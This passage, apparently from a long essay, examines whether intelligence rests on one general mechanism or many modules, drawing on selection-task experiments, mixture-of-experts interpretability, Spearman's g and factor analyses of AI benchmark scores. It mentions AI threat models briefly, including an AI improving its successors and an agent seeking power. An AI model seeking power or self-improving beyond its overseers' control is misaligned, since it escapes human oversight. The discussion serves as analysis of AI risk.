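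A rival theory says that people are good at reasoning about permissions in general. Cosmides and colleagues tested it with an imaginary tribe whose law required people to tie red volcanic rock around one ankle before doing a certain activity. All three versions of the law were permissions, but 20 of 25 students chose the right cards when the activity was going out at night, which students regard as a benefit, compared with 13 of 25 for staying at home and 11 of 25 for taking out the garbage. When the story made the garbage law a safety precaution, 18 of 25 chose correctly. Cosmides and colleagues attribute this to another evolved mechanism for dealing with hazards.

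In their largest experiment, the rule was always that only children who lived in a certain city could attend its good school. Versions of the story differed in whether the volunteers who assigned places stood to benefit from breaking the rule, intended to break it, and could easily do so. When all three conditions held, 64% of people chose the right cards. The share fell to about 46% with two conditions and 26% with one or none.

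Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995), in *Relevance theory explains the selection task*, argue instead that people hardly reason about the cards, and pick those that the wording and context make seem relevant. To show this, they invented a free-market principality whose prince boasts that everyone of working age has a job. Nobody in the story is cheating anyone, but 70% of people chose the right cards, presumably because "unemployed person" is a familiar idea. When the prince said instead that everyone over 65 is without a job, 25% chose correctly.

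Relevance can also lower scores on a rule about permission. *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?* (Sperber and Girotto, 2002) describes an experiment about a rule that travellers to East Africa must have a cholera vaccination. When people had to check whether travellers had obeyed the rule, 62% chose the right cards. When the story explained that the rule was no longer in force and asked whether misinformed travellers had obeyed it anyway, 15% chose the right cards, and most looked for people who had obeyed.

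Cosmides and colleagues reply that in the school experiment the rule and its meaning stayed the same while performance changed. They add that a violation should be most relevant when volunteers want to cheat and would benefit from it but face measures to prevent it, yet people did worse in that case than when cheating was easy. The objection is fair, but it depends on a judgement about which discoveries people find relevant, and the theory gives no exact way to calculate relevance.

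The task has not settled the dispute. *The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) combined 228 experiments. Among people who made one of the four most common selections, 19% chose the correct cards with abstract rules, 29% with everyday rules and 64% with rules about what people may or must do. The pattern is robust, but Ragni and colleagues count at least 15 theories to explain it. The principality shows that people can do well without any cheats to detect, and the tribal laws show that a permission is not enough to make them do well. Neither result shows whether the relevant skill evolved or people learned it.

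Sperber also believes in modules. He thinks the sense of relevance comes from an evolved module for understanding what other people mean, so this dispute is partly about which module is responsible. Content effects can also arise without an evolved cheat detector. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* found them in systems with no evolutionary history, though these systems learned from human writing and could have picked up human habits from it.

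### Evidence for general processes

Experiments on ferrets offer some support for the opposing view. In the 1980s and 1990s, Mriganka Sur and colleagues at MIT operated on newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes reached the part of the brain that normally handles sound. Cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, although their arrangement was less orderly. Ferrets trained to respond differently to lights and sounds treated signals arriving by this route as lights. The function of a patch of cortex therefore depends partly on its input.

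Similarly, Marina Bedny and colleagues found in 2011 that in people blind from birth, parts of the visual cortex respond to spoken language, and more strongly to sentences than to lists of unconnected words. The visual cortex is very unlikely to have evolved to process grammar. These findings count against the idea that genes fix each region's function, but not against modules as such. Flexible tissue could still divide into specialised parts as a child grows, and Carruthers does not require modules to be innate.

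The Cambridge neuroscientist John Duncan identified a better candidate for a common mechanism, the multiple-demand network. This set of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes becomes more active when people do almost any difficult task, from arithmetic to remembering locations. Regions that specialise in language respond strongly to sentences but very little to arithmetic, so the human brain seems to have both general and specialised parts. However, brain scans measure activity, and one region can perform different computations in different tasks. An area once thought to serve only face recognition also responds to cars and birds, and the same tissue could be serving several modules.

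Another argument for general processes is that people have skills that evolution never selected for, such as algebra. Defenders of modularity answer that a module responds to whatever resembles the inputs it evolved for, so reading, for example, might use older mechanisms for recognising shapes. Their critics doubt that such chance resemblances are common enough to explain how people reason about unfamiliar problems.

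Cosmides and Tooby (2002), in *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, distinguish dedicated intelligence, which solves a fixed set of problems, from improvisational intelligence, which finds solutions to new ones. They think humans have both, but find it deeply puzzling how improvisational intelligence could have evolved. The positive correlations among human test scores (the "positive manifold") might also be evidence of a general process, but modules that share parts could produce the same pattern.

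### Whether the two sides disagree

Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, argue that the debate over modularity rests on a confusion between levels of analysis. Scientists can describe vanilla ice cream by its taste or by the molecule responsible for the taste. Both descriptions can be true, and leaving out the flavour is not a flaw in a drawing of the molecule.

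They distinguish three levels for describing a mind. The intentional level contains a person who has beliefs and makes decisions. The functional level contains only mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs, and the implementational level contains physical things such as cells. They think Fodor worked at the intentional level, where a module is a part of the mind outside the person's knowledge and control. A mind made entirely of such parts would indeed be strange, because no one would be in charge.

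Evolutionary psychologists work at the functional level, where a module is any mechanism with a function. Barrett and Kurzban had already proposed this definition in *Modularity in cognition* (2006) to replace Fodor's list. Under this definition, massive modularity is almost a truism, since even the feeling of being in charge must come from mechanisms. Pietraszewski and Wertz add that encapsulation is meaningless at this level, because every mechanism accepts some inputs and not others.

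They are probably right that much of the debate was at cross purposes, but the last point goes too far. Even if we describe two mechanisms purely by their inputs, one may be able to access far more of the system's stored information than the other. The philosopher Jonathan Egeland objected in 2024 that most defenders of massive modularity claim not only that mechanisms have jobs but also that each one deals with a particular domain, which some of their opponents deny.

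Egeland's version of the question is the one that matters for general intelligence. A part can have a specialised job and still serve every domain. For example, a mechanism that holds a few items in memory helps with cooking, chess and chemistry. Showing that a mind has many mechanisms therefore doesn't show that it lacks one that serves every domain.

### How a mixture-of-experts model works

Researchers can inspect every part of a neural network and switch parts off. Many large language models have a built-in division of labour called a mixture of experts, and *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) describes how it works. Goldfeder and colleagues cited such models as a sign that specialisation is useful.

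A language model processes text in a series of layers, and within each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers, x. An ordinary model then passes x through a network that uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model has several such networks side by side, the experts, typically between 8 and 128 in each layer. A small component called the router chooses among them. It multiplies x by a grid of learned numbers to obtain a score hᵢ for each expert i, and then converts the scores into probabilities:

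gᵢ = exp(hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ)

The router keeps only the k experts with the highest probabilities. The output of the layer is

y = Σ gᵢ · Eᵢ(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and the sum runs over the chosen experts. To use invented numbers, suppose a layer has four experts, k is 2, and the scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1. The probabilities are then about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The layer runs the first two experts and ignores the others, and its output is 0.64 times the first expert's output plus 0.24 times the second's.

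The next layer has its own router and experts, so each token is routed repeatedly as it passes through the model. The model may use as little as 2–15% of its parameters for each token, which reduces the computation needed to run it. Developers don't choose what each expert specialises in. Training adjusts the router and the experts together, and developers usually add a penalty for sending most tokens to a few experts, since the others would learn little.

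### What the experts specialise in

Lasy and colleagues tested whether the experts in a mixture-of-experts model specialise by subject, as the name suggests, with one handling medicine and another law. They studied two models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features, each ideally corresponding to one recognisable concept. For each expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it, then grouped all the experts' features into about 50 clusters by meaning.

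If each expert had a single subject, its 20 features should fall into one cluster. Features picked at random would fall into about 16.6. The actual average was 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in the other model, so a typical expert handles scattered topics that are somewhat more related than random ones. Expecting exactly one cluster is rather strict, because a broad subject such as medicine could reasonably cover several of the 50, though it is unlikely to cover eleven.

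Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons for the scatter. The first is that topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other. The second is that when a batch of training text is mostly about one topic, such as law, the penalty for uneven use pushes the router to spread that topic's tokens over many experts instead of one.

Other researchers find that experts divide by type of operation. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes early-layer experts that join fragments of words, middle-layer experts that deal with syntax, and later experts that retrieve domain knowledge or enforce correct formatting. Some do look like subject specialists, such as one for patent and legal citations. But an expert that joins word fragments is like the memory mechanism above, in that its job is narrow but useful in nearly every domain.

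Specialisation by subject is clearer among the individual neurons inside the experts. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, scored each neuron in six models by how much it contributed to the output on each kind of text. The texts covered chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code, some of them in two formats. For each kind, they picked the top 6.25% of neurons in every layer and compared the selections.

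| Comparison | Overlap between the two sets of neurons |
|---|---|
| Two samples of the same kind of text | 58–74% |
| Two different kinds of text | 15–24% |
| Two random selections | About 6% |

The first row shows that the models have neurons that specialise by subject, and disabling a subject's top neurons confirmed that the models rely on them. These neurons are spread over experts that are also used for other subjects, which helps explain why researchers who looked only at whole experts disagreed. The second row shows some sharing, since the overlap between different kinds of text is two to four times what would be expected by chance.

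The format of the text mattered as well as its subject. When Zhou and colleagues compared free-form and multiple-choice texts on the same subject, the overlap in selected neurons averaged only 35% across the selection sizes they tried. Some neurons that appear to specialise in medicine may therefore specialise in a particular question format.

### Sharing across languages and tasks

Translations are a useful test because they change the words but keep the meaning. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared how two models route Hebrew and English. In Nvidia's Nemotron, 94 of the 128 experts (73%) were not used markedly more for either language. In Alibaba's Qwen, 56% of the experts were. Models that do similar work can therefore differ in how much they share experts between languages. These figures describe only how the router distributes tokens, so two experts used for different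 languages could still have learned the same operation.

Tracing a model's computation gives more direct evidence. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, names the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features, including ones for smallness and for opposites, were active in all three languages, while other features determined the language of the answer. They also found that features the model uses to add two numbers were active when it had to work out the year of a journal volume in a citation. The model therefore reuses particular skills in different settings, but a model could contain thousands of reusable skills without having one process behind them all.

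### Specialised parts in a general system

A mind can solve many kinds of problem without a common mechanism. Cosmides and Tooby argue that the more dedicated mechanisms a mind has, the more kinds of problem it can solve. It is harder to make a mind adaptable by adding mechanisms, because a new problem may need several of them at once. Cosmides and Tooby suggest that humans improvise using further mechanisms that track where and when each piece of information holds, so that the mind can combine pieces from different modules without confusing them.

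Fodor objected to the idea of a mind made only of specialists, because a dispatcher would have to send each input to the right specialist, and the dispatcher would have to handle every domain. The psychologist Clark Barrett replied that no dispatcher is necessary if all the parts post their results in a shared workspace and each specialist takes only what fits it, as an enzyme binds only to certain molecules. Mixture-of-experts models do have a dispatcher, but it is tiny compared with the experts. The experts also share a good deal of the model, since every token passes through the same attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text. Such a system has specialised parts but is still general in the sense of breadth.

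Disabling parts of a model is a better test for a common mechanism than checking whether its skills use the same neurons. Overlap between neurons is weak evidence either way, because unrelated skills can share neurons if the model rarely needs them together, and two separate groups of neurons can hold copies of the same procedure. It would be strong evidence for modules rather than a common mechanism if researchers could remove a model's ability in any one domain without harming the others, and found no part whose removal harmed reasoning in all of them. They would have to exclude the parts that only read the question and write the answer, because every task needs those.

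Training can also test whether skills depend on a single process. If training a model on mathematics greatly improves its mathematics but not its programming, planning or medical reasoning, these skills probably do not depend on one process. Improvement in all of them would suggest that they share something, although it could be several reusable skills rather than a single mechanism. The evidence so far supports neither complete separation nor a single mechanism, since researchers have found neurons tied to particular subjects, operations used across many subjects, and concepts that work in several languages in the networks they have examined.

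Of the four threat models, rapid self-improvement depends most on how much a system relies on one general mechanism rather than many modules. If one mechanism produces most of a system's skills, an AI that improves this mechanism in its successor improves nearly all of the successor's skills at once. If the skills come from many modules, as the economist Robin Hanson expects, an AI could get better at AI research without getting better at persuasion or virology. Power-seeking, for example, depends less on internal design, because an agent built from modules could still seek power as long as it can combine information from its modules into a plan.

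## The general factor in human test scores

Researchers who scan brains or disable neurons look for the parts of a mind, while psychologists who use mental tests compare whole people. These psychologists give many people the same tests and examine how the scores vary together. People who do well on one test tend to do well on the rest, and psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether this is because some people have more of a single ability.

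### Spearman's schoolboys

For *General Intelligence* (1904), Spearman took examination results from a small preparatory school and adjusted them for age. He also measured how small a difference in pitch each boy could hear, and obtained a ranking of their musical talent. The table gives the correlations he observed. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they show no such tendency. The last column comes from applying a modern method to his figures.

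| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – | 0.65 |

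All the correlations are positive, a pattern called a positive manifold. Even scores in Latin and Greek correlate with pitch discrimination. Spearman had data on at most 33 boys, and only 22 for the pitch correlations, but later researchers have found the same pattern in large samples and many cultures.

Spearman also noticed that the correlations shrink in nearly the same order in every row. A single hidden quantity would have this effect. Suppose each boy has some amount of g, and his score on test i, measured from the average, is

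scoreᵢ = λᵢ · g + sᵢ

where sᵢ stands for whatever affects that test alone, including luck. The number λᵢ is the test's loading, which is its correlation with g. If the s terms are independent of g and of one another, two tests can correlate only through g, and their correlation is the product of their loadings:

rᵢⱼ = λᵢ · λⱼ

Factor analysis works backwards from the correlations to the loadings. A computer searches for the six loadings whose products best match all the correlations in the table. For example, classics and music should correlate at 0.96 × 0.65, or about 0.62, and the observed correlation is 0.63. The worst fit is for French and pitch, where the product is 0.59 and the observed correlation is 0.65.

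The square of a loading is the share of a test's variance (the spread of its scores) that the factor accounts for. This share is 92% for classics and 42% for music, and it averages 63% over the six measures. The average is usually somewhat lower in modern batteries (sets of tests). *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* puts the typical share at 40–60%. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts it at 40–50%, with an average correlation between tests of 0.45 to 0.50.

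The share also depends on the method. Many researchers use principal components, a related technique that does not separate what tests have in common from what is peculiar to each. It gives 68% for Spearman's table. *The dependability of the general factor of intelligence* (Major, 2010) found that a general factor from a small battery of tests is too inaccurate for theoretical research, especially when researchers extract it with principal components.

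### The hierarchy of abilities

Spearman concluded that dissimilar abilities correlate only because they all draw on one central function, or group of functions, whose nature he left open. Similar subjects also shared something more specific. After he corrected for measurement error, what two Latin exercises had in common correlated at only 0.86 with what two French exercises had in common, so each language involved something that the other did not.

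Larger studies found many such clusters, and no one now defends the theory that tests share nothing except g. Psychologists instead describe a hierarchy, following John Carroll's 1993 survey of the field. Narrow abilities are at the bottom, and broad ones, such as solving unfamiliar problems or drawing on acquired knowledge, are in the middle. People who are strong in one broad ability tend to be strong in others too, so a further round of factor analysis puts g at the top. According to Ilić and Gignac, a recent version has about 16 broad abilities.

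The general factor depends little on the choice of tests. *Still just 1 g* (2008), by Wendy Johnson and colleagues, compared five test batteries that 500 Dutch seamen had taken, including many tests of perception and dexterity. The general factors from different batteries correlated at 0.95 or more, except in comparisons with a battery of just four very similar pattern puzzles, where the lowest correlation was 0.77.

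### A factor is not yet a cause

*Psychometric g* is the factor that researchers calculate from test scores. *Psychological g* would be something inside people that makes the scores correlate. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) explains the difference with lakes. Suppose ecologists measure water quality and the number and variety of plants and animals in many lakes, and find that lakes that do well on one measure do well on all. They could calculate a general factor for lakes without having to believe that a lake energy causes it. Psychologists have proposed mental energy, processing speed, working memory and brain size as the cause of human g, but have not agreed on any of them.

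In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), the statistician Cosma Shalizi argues that once every test is known to correlate positively with every other (a "positive manifold"), finding a general factor adds almost nothing. Algebra guarantees that such tests have a leading factor on which all of them load positively. That factor need not account for much of the variance, but it usually does. Shalizi generated random positive correlations among five imaginary tests a thousand times, and a single factor accounted for 47% of the variance on average. He also complains that test construction is circular, because psychologists accept a new intelligence test only if it correlates with the old ones.

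He is right about the algebra, but it doesn't explain why the correlations are positive. A single general ability is one possible explanation, but there are others.

### Thomson's overlapping samples

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed how positive correlations can arise without any general ability. Suppose a mind has 100 elementary abilities, all independent of one another, so that being strong in one says nothing about being strong in the next. A test score is the sum of the abilities the test draws on. Test A draws on a random 50 of them and test B on a random 60, so by chance they share about half of B's, or 30. If each ability varies equally from person to person, the correlation is the number of shared abilities divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

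r = 30 / √(50 × 60) ≈ 0.55

That is slightly above the usual correlation between real tests. If ten tests each draw on a random half of the pool, a given ability has about a one in a thousand chance of being used in all ten, so probably no ability is common to the whole battery.

Factor analysis would still find a general factor. The same correlation equals √0.5 × √0.6, or 0.71 × 0.77, a product of one number for each test. Spearman's equation has the same form. The only difference is that a test's loading now measures how much of the pool it uses.

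Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, tried a variant of this idea with dice. Each die stood for an elementary ability, and each of ten test scores was the sum of some of the dice. No die counted towards more than five tests. He and his students threw 145 dice 36 times, once for each boy in an imaginary class. The scores passed the mathematical check that Spearman used to detect a general factor. Thomson warned that this did not show general ability to be a fiction, since the correlations were equally compatible with its existence.

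Shalizi repeated the exercise in a simulation with 2,766 independent abilities, 11 tests and 1,000 people. One factor accounted for 48% of the variance, although the average over a thousand repetitions was only 29%. He admits that the simulated scores fit a single factor almost perfectly, which real people's scores never do.

Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised other difficulties, which van der Maas and colleagues summarise. Some very narrow tests load highly on the general factor, although they should draw on few abilities. Scores for repeating a list of digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, although the two tasks seem to share a great deal. Brain damage can destroy one skill and spare the others, whereas damage to widely shared abilities should impair many skills. These facts are strong evidence against the idea that tests draw random samples from a pool of equally important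 abilities, but weaker evidence against any overlap between tests, because some abilities could matter far more than others.

More recently, Tredoux (2025) argued in *A gaggle of g's* that Thomson's model is purely illustrative and only restates Spearman's ideas. This is fair as a claim about statistical fit. But *Measuring mental capacity*, which fits both models to test scores, points out that they imply radically different accounts of the brain even though no statistical test can separate them. They also predict different effects from an intervention. Raising Spearman's g would raise every score, while strengthening one of Thomson's hundred abilities would slightly raise scores only on the tests that use it.

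### Abilities that help one another grow

Van der Maas and colleagues offer another explanation, called mutualism, in which abilities start out independent and come to correlate as a child develops. A better short-term memory, for instance, helps a child to learn better strategies, and better strategies make memory more efficient. They borrow an equation from ecology:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

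Here xᵢ is the current level of ability i, aᵢ is how fast it grows, and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach by itself. Mᵢⱼ is the help that it gets from ability j, and the sum runs over all the other abilities. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

so each ability ends at its own limit plus the help it receives from the rest.

In the main simulation, 1,000 people each have 16 abilities. The limits average 3 and are independent of one another, and every M is 0.05. The final scores nevertheless correlate at about 0.5. Solving the equation shows why:

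xᵢ = (Kᵢ + 0.2 × the sum of all 16 limits) / 1.05

The sum is the same for all of a person's abilities, so someone whose limits are high on average does better at everything. Two people can still reach the same overall level, one through exceptional memory and the other through exceptional language. If someone's memory limit rose by 1, their memory would improve by about 1.14 and each other ability by about 0.19.

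The model also explains why toddlers' test scores barely predict later intelligence. A 1949 study found essentially no correlation between scores in the first three years and scores at 18, and in the simulation the initial levels of abilities are likewise unrelated to their final levels. The model also produces a hierarchy if abilities of the same kind strengthen one another more than they strengthen the rest. These results show only that mutualism could cause the positive manifold, because van der Maas and colleagues chose the strength of these effects themselves and did not fit the model to real test scores.

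### Shared bottlenecks

Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, builds on Thomson's model and adds psychological detail to it. In this theory, every test draws on some processes that serve one domain, such as handling words, and on others that serve all domains. The processes that serve all domains are the executive processes, which keep information up to date in the mind, suppress distractions and shift attention between tasks.

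As *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* explains, the theory holds that other processes in the same domain can make up for a weak domain-specific process, but nothing can make up for a weak general one. A reader who doesn't know a word may guess its meaning from the context. Someone who loses track of the intermediate steps 60% of the time will solve at most 40% of the puzzles that need them, however good their vocabulary or arithmetic. Scores on verbal, numerical and spatial tests correlate because the same general processes limit performance on all of them. Similar tests correlate more strongly because they also share domain-specific processes, as Burgoyne and colleagues (2022) note.

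Kovacs and Conway (2019) regard IQ as an index of specific abilities. On this view, g is real as a statistic but corresponds to no single ability. A consumer price index similarly summarizes thousands of prices without causing any of them.

The theory has some experimental support. In *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, people solved difficult pattern puzzles while doing a second task. Their performance fell when the second task occupied their executive processes, but not when it only filled their short-term storage for sounds or images. However, the theory is hard to refute because it does not list exactly which executive processes are responsible. *Getting Spearman off the skyhook*, a reply to Kovacs and Conway, suggests a compromise in which many separate biological causes add up to g, but g still acts as a single trait at the psychological level.

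Process overlap theory is closer than Thomson's model to a common mechanism, because it includes some processes that serve every domain. But there are several of these processes, and people can differ in each one separately.

### The case for a real general ability

Few measures in psychology predict as much as g does. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* cites evidence that it predicts job performance, educational attainment and health. Kaufman and colleagues (2012) extracted one general factor from children's ability tests and another from tests of school achievement, and found that the two correlated at 0.83 on average. Defenders of g doubt that an artefact would predict so much.

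But an index can predict an outcome well without being a cause of it. Shalizi imagines adding fitness tests and ratings of physical attractiveness to an IQ score. The total would probably predict success in life better than IQ alone, but no one would think it measured a single trait. Specific abilities also improve predictions beyond those from g alone, according to *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004).

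Thomson's model also predicts the agreement between batteries, which looks like better evidence because separate groups of psychologists designed the tests and still arrived at nearly the same factor. Suppose two batteries each contain 20 tests, and every test draws on a random half of the hundred abilities. Each battery's total then draws on almost the whole pool in roughly equal amounts, and the two totals correlate at about 0.95. Such agreement shows that the batteries measure the same thing, but that thing could be an average of many independent abilities.

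Researchers have reported general factors in mice, orangutans, dogs and deer, and Judith Burkart and colleagues surveyed the animal evidence in 2017. Animals have no schools or written examinations, so if g appears in mice, human culture is not necessary for it. That weakens the suspicion that g is just a by-product of good schools raising all of a child's marks at once. It does not show that a single ability is responsible. Mice that are calmer in a strange apparatus could do better on every task, and the abilities of animals can overlap or help one another just as those of humans can.

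Psychometric g is about as well established as anything in psychology, and a single underlying ability would explain it simply. However, rival theories explain the same correlations between test scores, and after a century of searching nobody has found the single ability. More correlations will not settle which explanation is right. Researchers would have to change one process in people and see which of their other abilities improve.

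### A population of identical minds

A general factor reflects how scores on different tests vary together within a group, so a group can be highly capable without showing one. Suppose a thousand exact copies of one brilliant person take twenty tests, and on each test they all get the same score. A correlation measures whether people who are above average on one test also tend to be above average on another. Since no copy is above average on any test, there is no correlation to calculate. If luck adds small differences, they are unrelated from one test to the next, so there is still no general factor. Mice can show a general factor even though they are far less capable than humans.

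If a single capacity explains why humans build ships and chimpanzees do not, nearly every human may have it to much the same degree. It would then contribute almost nothing to g, which reflects differences between people. We therefore can't use studies of g in humans to determine whether a common mechanism separates us from other apes.

The general factor, g, is not an amount of ability in the way that height is an amount of length. IQ scores place people relative to a population whose average is set at 100, so someone with an IQ of 150 is not one and a half times as capable as the average person. Ilić and Gignac point out that computer scientists often use "artificial general intelligence" to mean a level of ability, usually the human level, while psychologists find general intelligence among people at every level.

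None of the four threat models requires a general factor, because they all concern what particular systems can do, not how abilities vary across a population of systems. The evidence from g in humans is also too weak to show that intelligence is one quantity that an AI could increase in itself or its successors, which is how people who worry about rapid self-improvement sometimes picture it. If Spearman was right about the cause of g, raising one thing would raise every ability. If mutualism is right, improving one ability would also improve the others, but by much less. In Thomson's model, improving an ability would help only with the tasks that use it.

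## The general factor in AI benchmark scores

Language models differ widely in ability, and developers test many of them on the same benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Researchers can therefore apply Spearman's method to the scores, with models in place of the schoolboys and benchmarks in place of the examinations.

Ilić and Gignac did this on a large scale. In March 2024 they collected the scores of 3,862 models on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, then removed near-duplicates until 591 models remained. The scores formed a positive manifold. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that the general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, a larger share than is usual in humans. Models with more parameters tended to score higher on the general factor, though with diminishing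 returns. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, as exam marks partly reflect how much a student has studied.

Many models on public leaderboards are retrained or merged versions of a few originals, so they are not independent. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Cartography* that this makes results look more precise than they are. They compared six possible structures for the answers of more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. The structure that best predicted answers held back from the analysis had a general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark. A structure with no general factor predicted those answers almost as well (an average error of 0.22 instead of 0.21), but it was the worst at reproducing the correlations.

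### How a shared trend imitates a common ability

Newer models usually beat older ones at nearly everything. This alone can produce a positive correlation between two skills that have nothing in common. Suppose that one team at each company works on translation and another on chess, and that they share no methods or data. Each model's scores are

translation = t + u

chess = t + v

where t depends only on the release date and has a variance of 4 across all models. The terms u and v are independent noise, each with a variance of 1. Each score then has a variance of 5, and the two scores vary together only through t, so their covariance is 4. The correlation is

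r = 4 / √(5 × 5) = 0.8

Models released on the same day have the same t, so the correlation among them is zero. It is also zero across all models if we first subtract from each score the value expected for the model's release date. Spearman likewise adjusted his schoolboys' marks for age, since older boys would do better in every subject.

With twelve unrelated skills of this kind, the first principal component would account for (1 + 11 × 0.8) / 12, or about 82%, of the total variance. A high share is therefore weak evidence of a common ability when the models come from different years.

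Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports a median correlation of 0.73 between different benchmarks' rankings of AI models. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. But one of these benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and Epoch notes that almost any test would rank models so far apart in the same order.

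### The rise and fall of a first component

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute tracked the factor over time using the scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks, with 58% of the scores missing. For the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. When he subtracted each benchmark's linear trend over time, the share fell to 77%, but all ten correlations between benchmarks remained positive. Models that score above the trend on one benchmark therefore tend to score above it on the others.

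Krakauer also analysed separate periods, using four benchmarks that cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and short programs.

| Period | Models | Share of variance on the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer thinks the share fell because companies stopped following the same recipe of larger models and more data, and specialised in programming, tool use or long chains of reasoning. The last figure can't support this, because it comes from only four models. When he shuffled the scores of the seven models in the previous period, which destroys any real connection between benchmarks, the share still reached 64% about one time in twenty. With four models, a share that high would occur by chance more often.

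A fall from 92% to 77% on five benchmarks is better evidence, because each of the two periods includes seven models. But the fall may be due more to the tests than to the models. Once most models approach full marks on a benchmark, the remaining differences between them are largely noise, which lowers correlations. When Krakauer pooled all the periods for the four benchmarks, the share stayed above 90% throughout, partly because pooling reintroduces the trend over time.

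Krakauer also infers that models trade one skill for another. After he subtracted the first component, the ten correlations between the five benchmarks averaged −0.24, and seven of them were negative. But the component weights the benchmarks almost equally, so subtracting it is much like measuring each score from the model's own average. A model that is above its own average on some tests must be below it on others. With five tests, this forces the average correlation to about −0.25 whether or not the trade-off is real.

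### A frontier leaderboard in 2026

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a larger and more recent sample from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from all the main developers in the same way. On 6 July 2026, its leaderboard had enough scores for 421 configurations on twelve benchmarks. A configuration is a model at one setting of how long it reasons, so one model can appear several times. Only 96 had scores on all twelve, and the main results come from these. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the total variance.

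That is close to the 82% from the twelve unrelated skills above. But release date accounts for only about half of the variance in the leading factor in Zhu's data, while it would account for about 98% of the variance in a model's average score in the invented example.

Zhu then removed the date trend from every benchmark. The leading factor's share of the common variance (the variance that benchmarks share) fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This 14.9-point drop was just below the 15-point threshold Zhu had set in advance. The estimate was also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point drop. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the drop was 24 points.

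The drop after adjusting for release date doesn't show what causes the factor, and neither does the part that remains. If a single ability did grow from year to year, the adjustment would remove much of it along with any accidental trend. The remaining part could reflect differences in size and budget among models released on the same day, since a company with more money could improve many separate skills. In an earlier study that Zhu describes, Ryan Kearns adjusted scores for model size instead of date, and the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

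### Why a structural and a predictive test disagreed

Four of Zhu's benchmarks imitate paid professional work or long tasks with software tools. Zhu ran two tests of whether these economic benchmarks measure anything that the others don't.

In the structural test, Zhu checked whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. A second factor counts only if it explains more variance than the second factor usually found in random data of the same size. Here that threshold was the variance of 1.57 benchmarks, and the second factor explained only 0.91. Zhu therefore found no separate economic factor, before or after adjusting for date.

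The predictive test holds out one economic benchmark and predicts its scores from the other eleven. Predictions from a model's average score explained 77% of the variance, while those from three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small, but on three of the four benchmarks it was unlikely to be due to chance. It also depended on the method. Predictions based on decision trees were less accurate overall, and they were better with the single average than with the three factors.

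These results are compatible because patterns too weak to stand out from random data can still slightly improve predictions. The three factors also improved predictions for most of the other eight benchmarks, by at least as much on average. The extra information is therefore spread across the benchmarks and does not point to a special ability for economic work.

The general factor matters for the misuse threat model because evaluators cannot test every dangerous skill. If the factor extends to dangerous skills, evaluators could roughly estimate a model's ability at an untested skill from its average benchmark score. The estimate would be least accurate for models that developers had trained specifically for that skill.

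### Deep or contingent

Epoch AI condenses many benchmarks into one number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each benchmark, it fits a curve that relates a model's index to its expected score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

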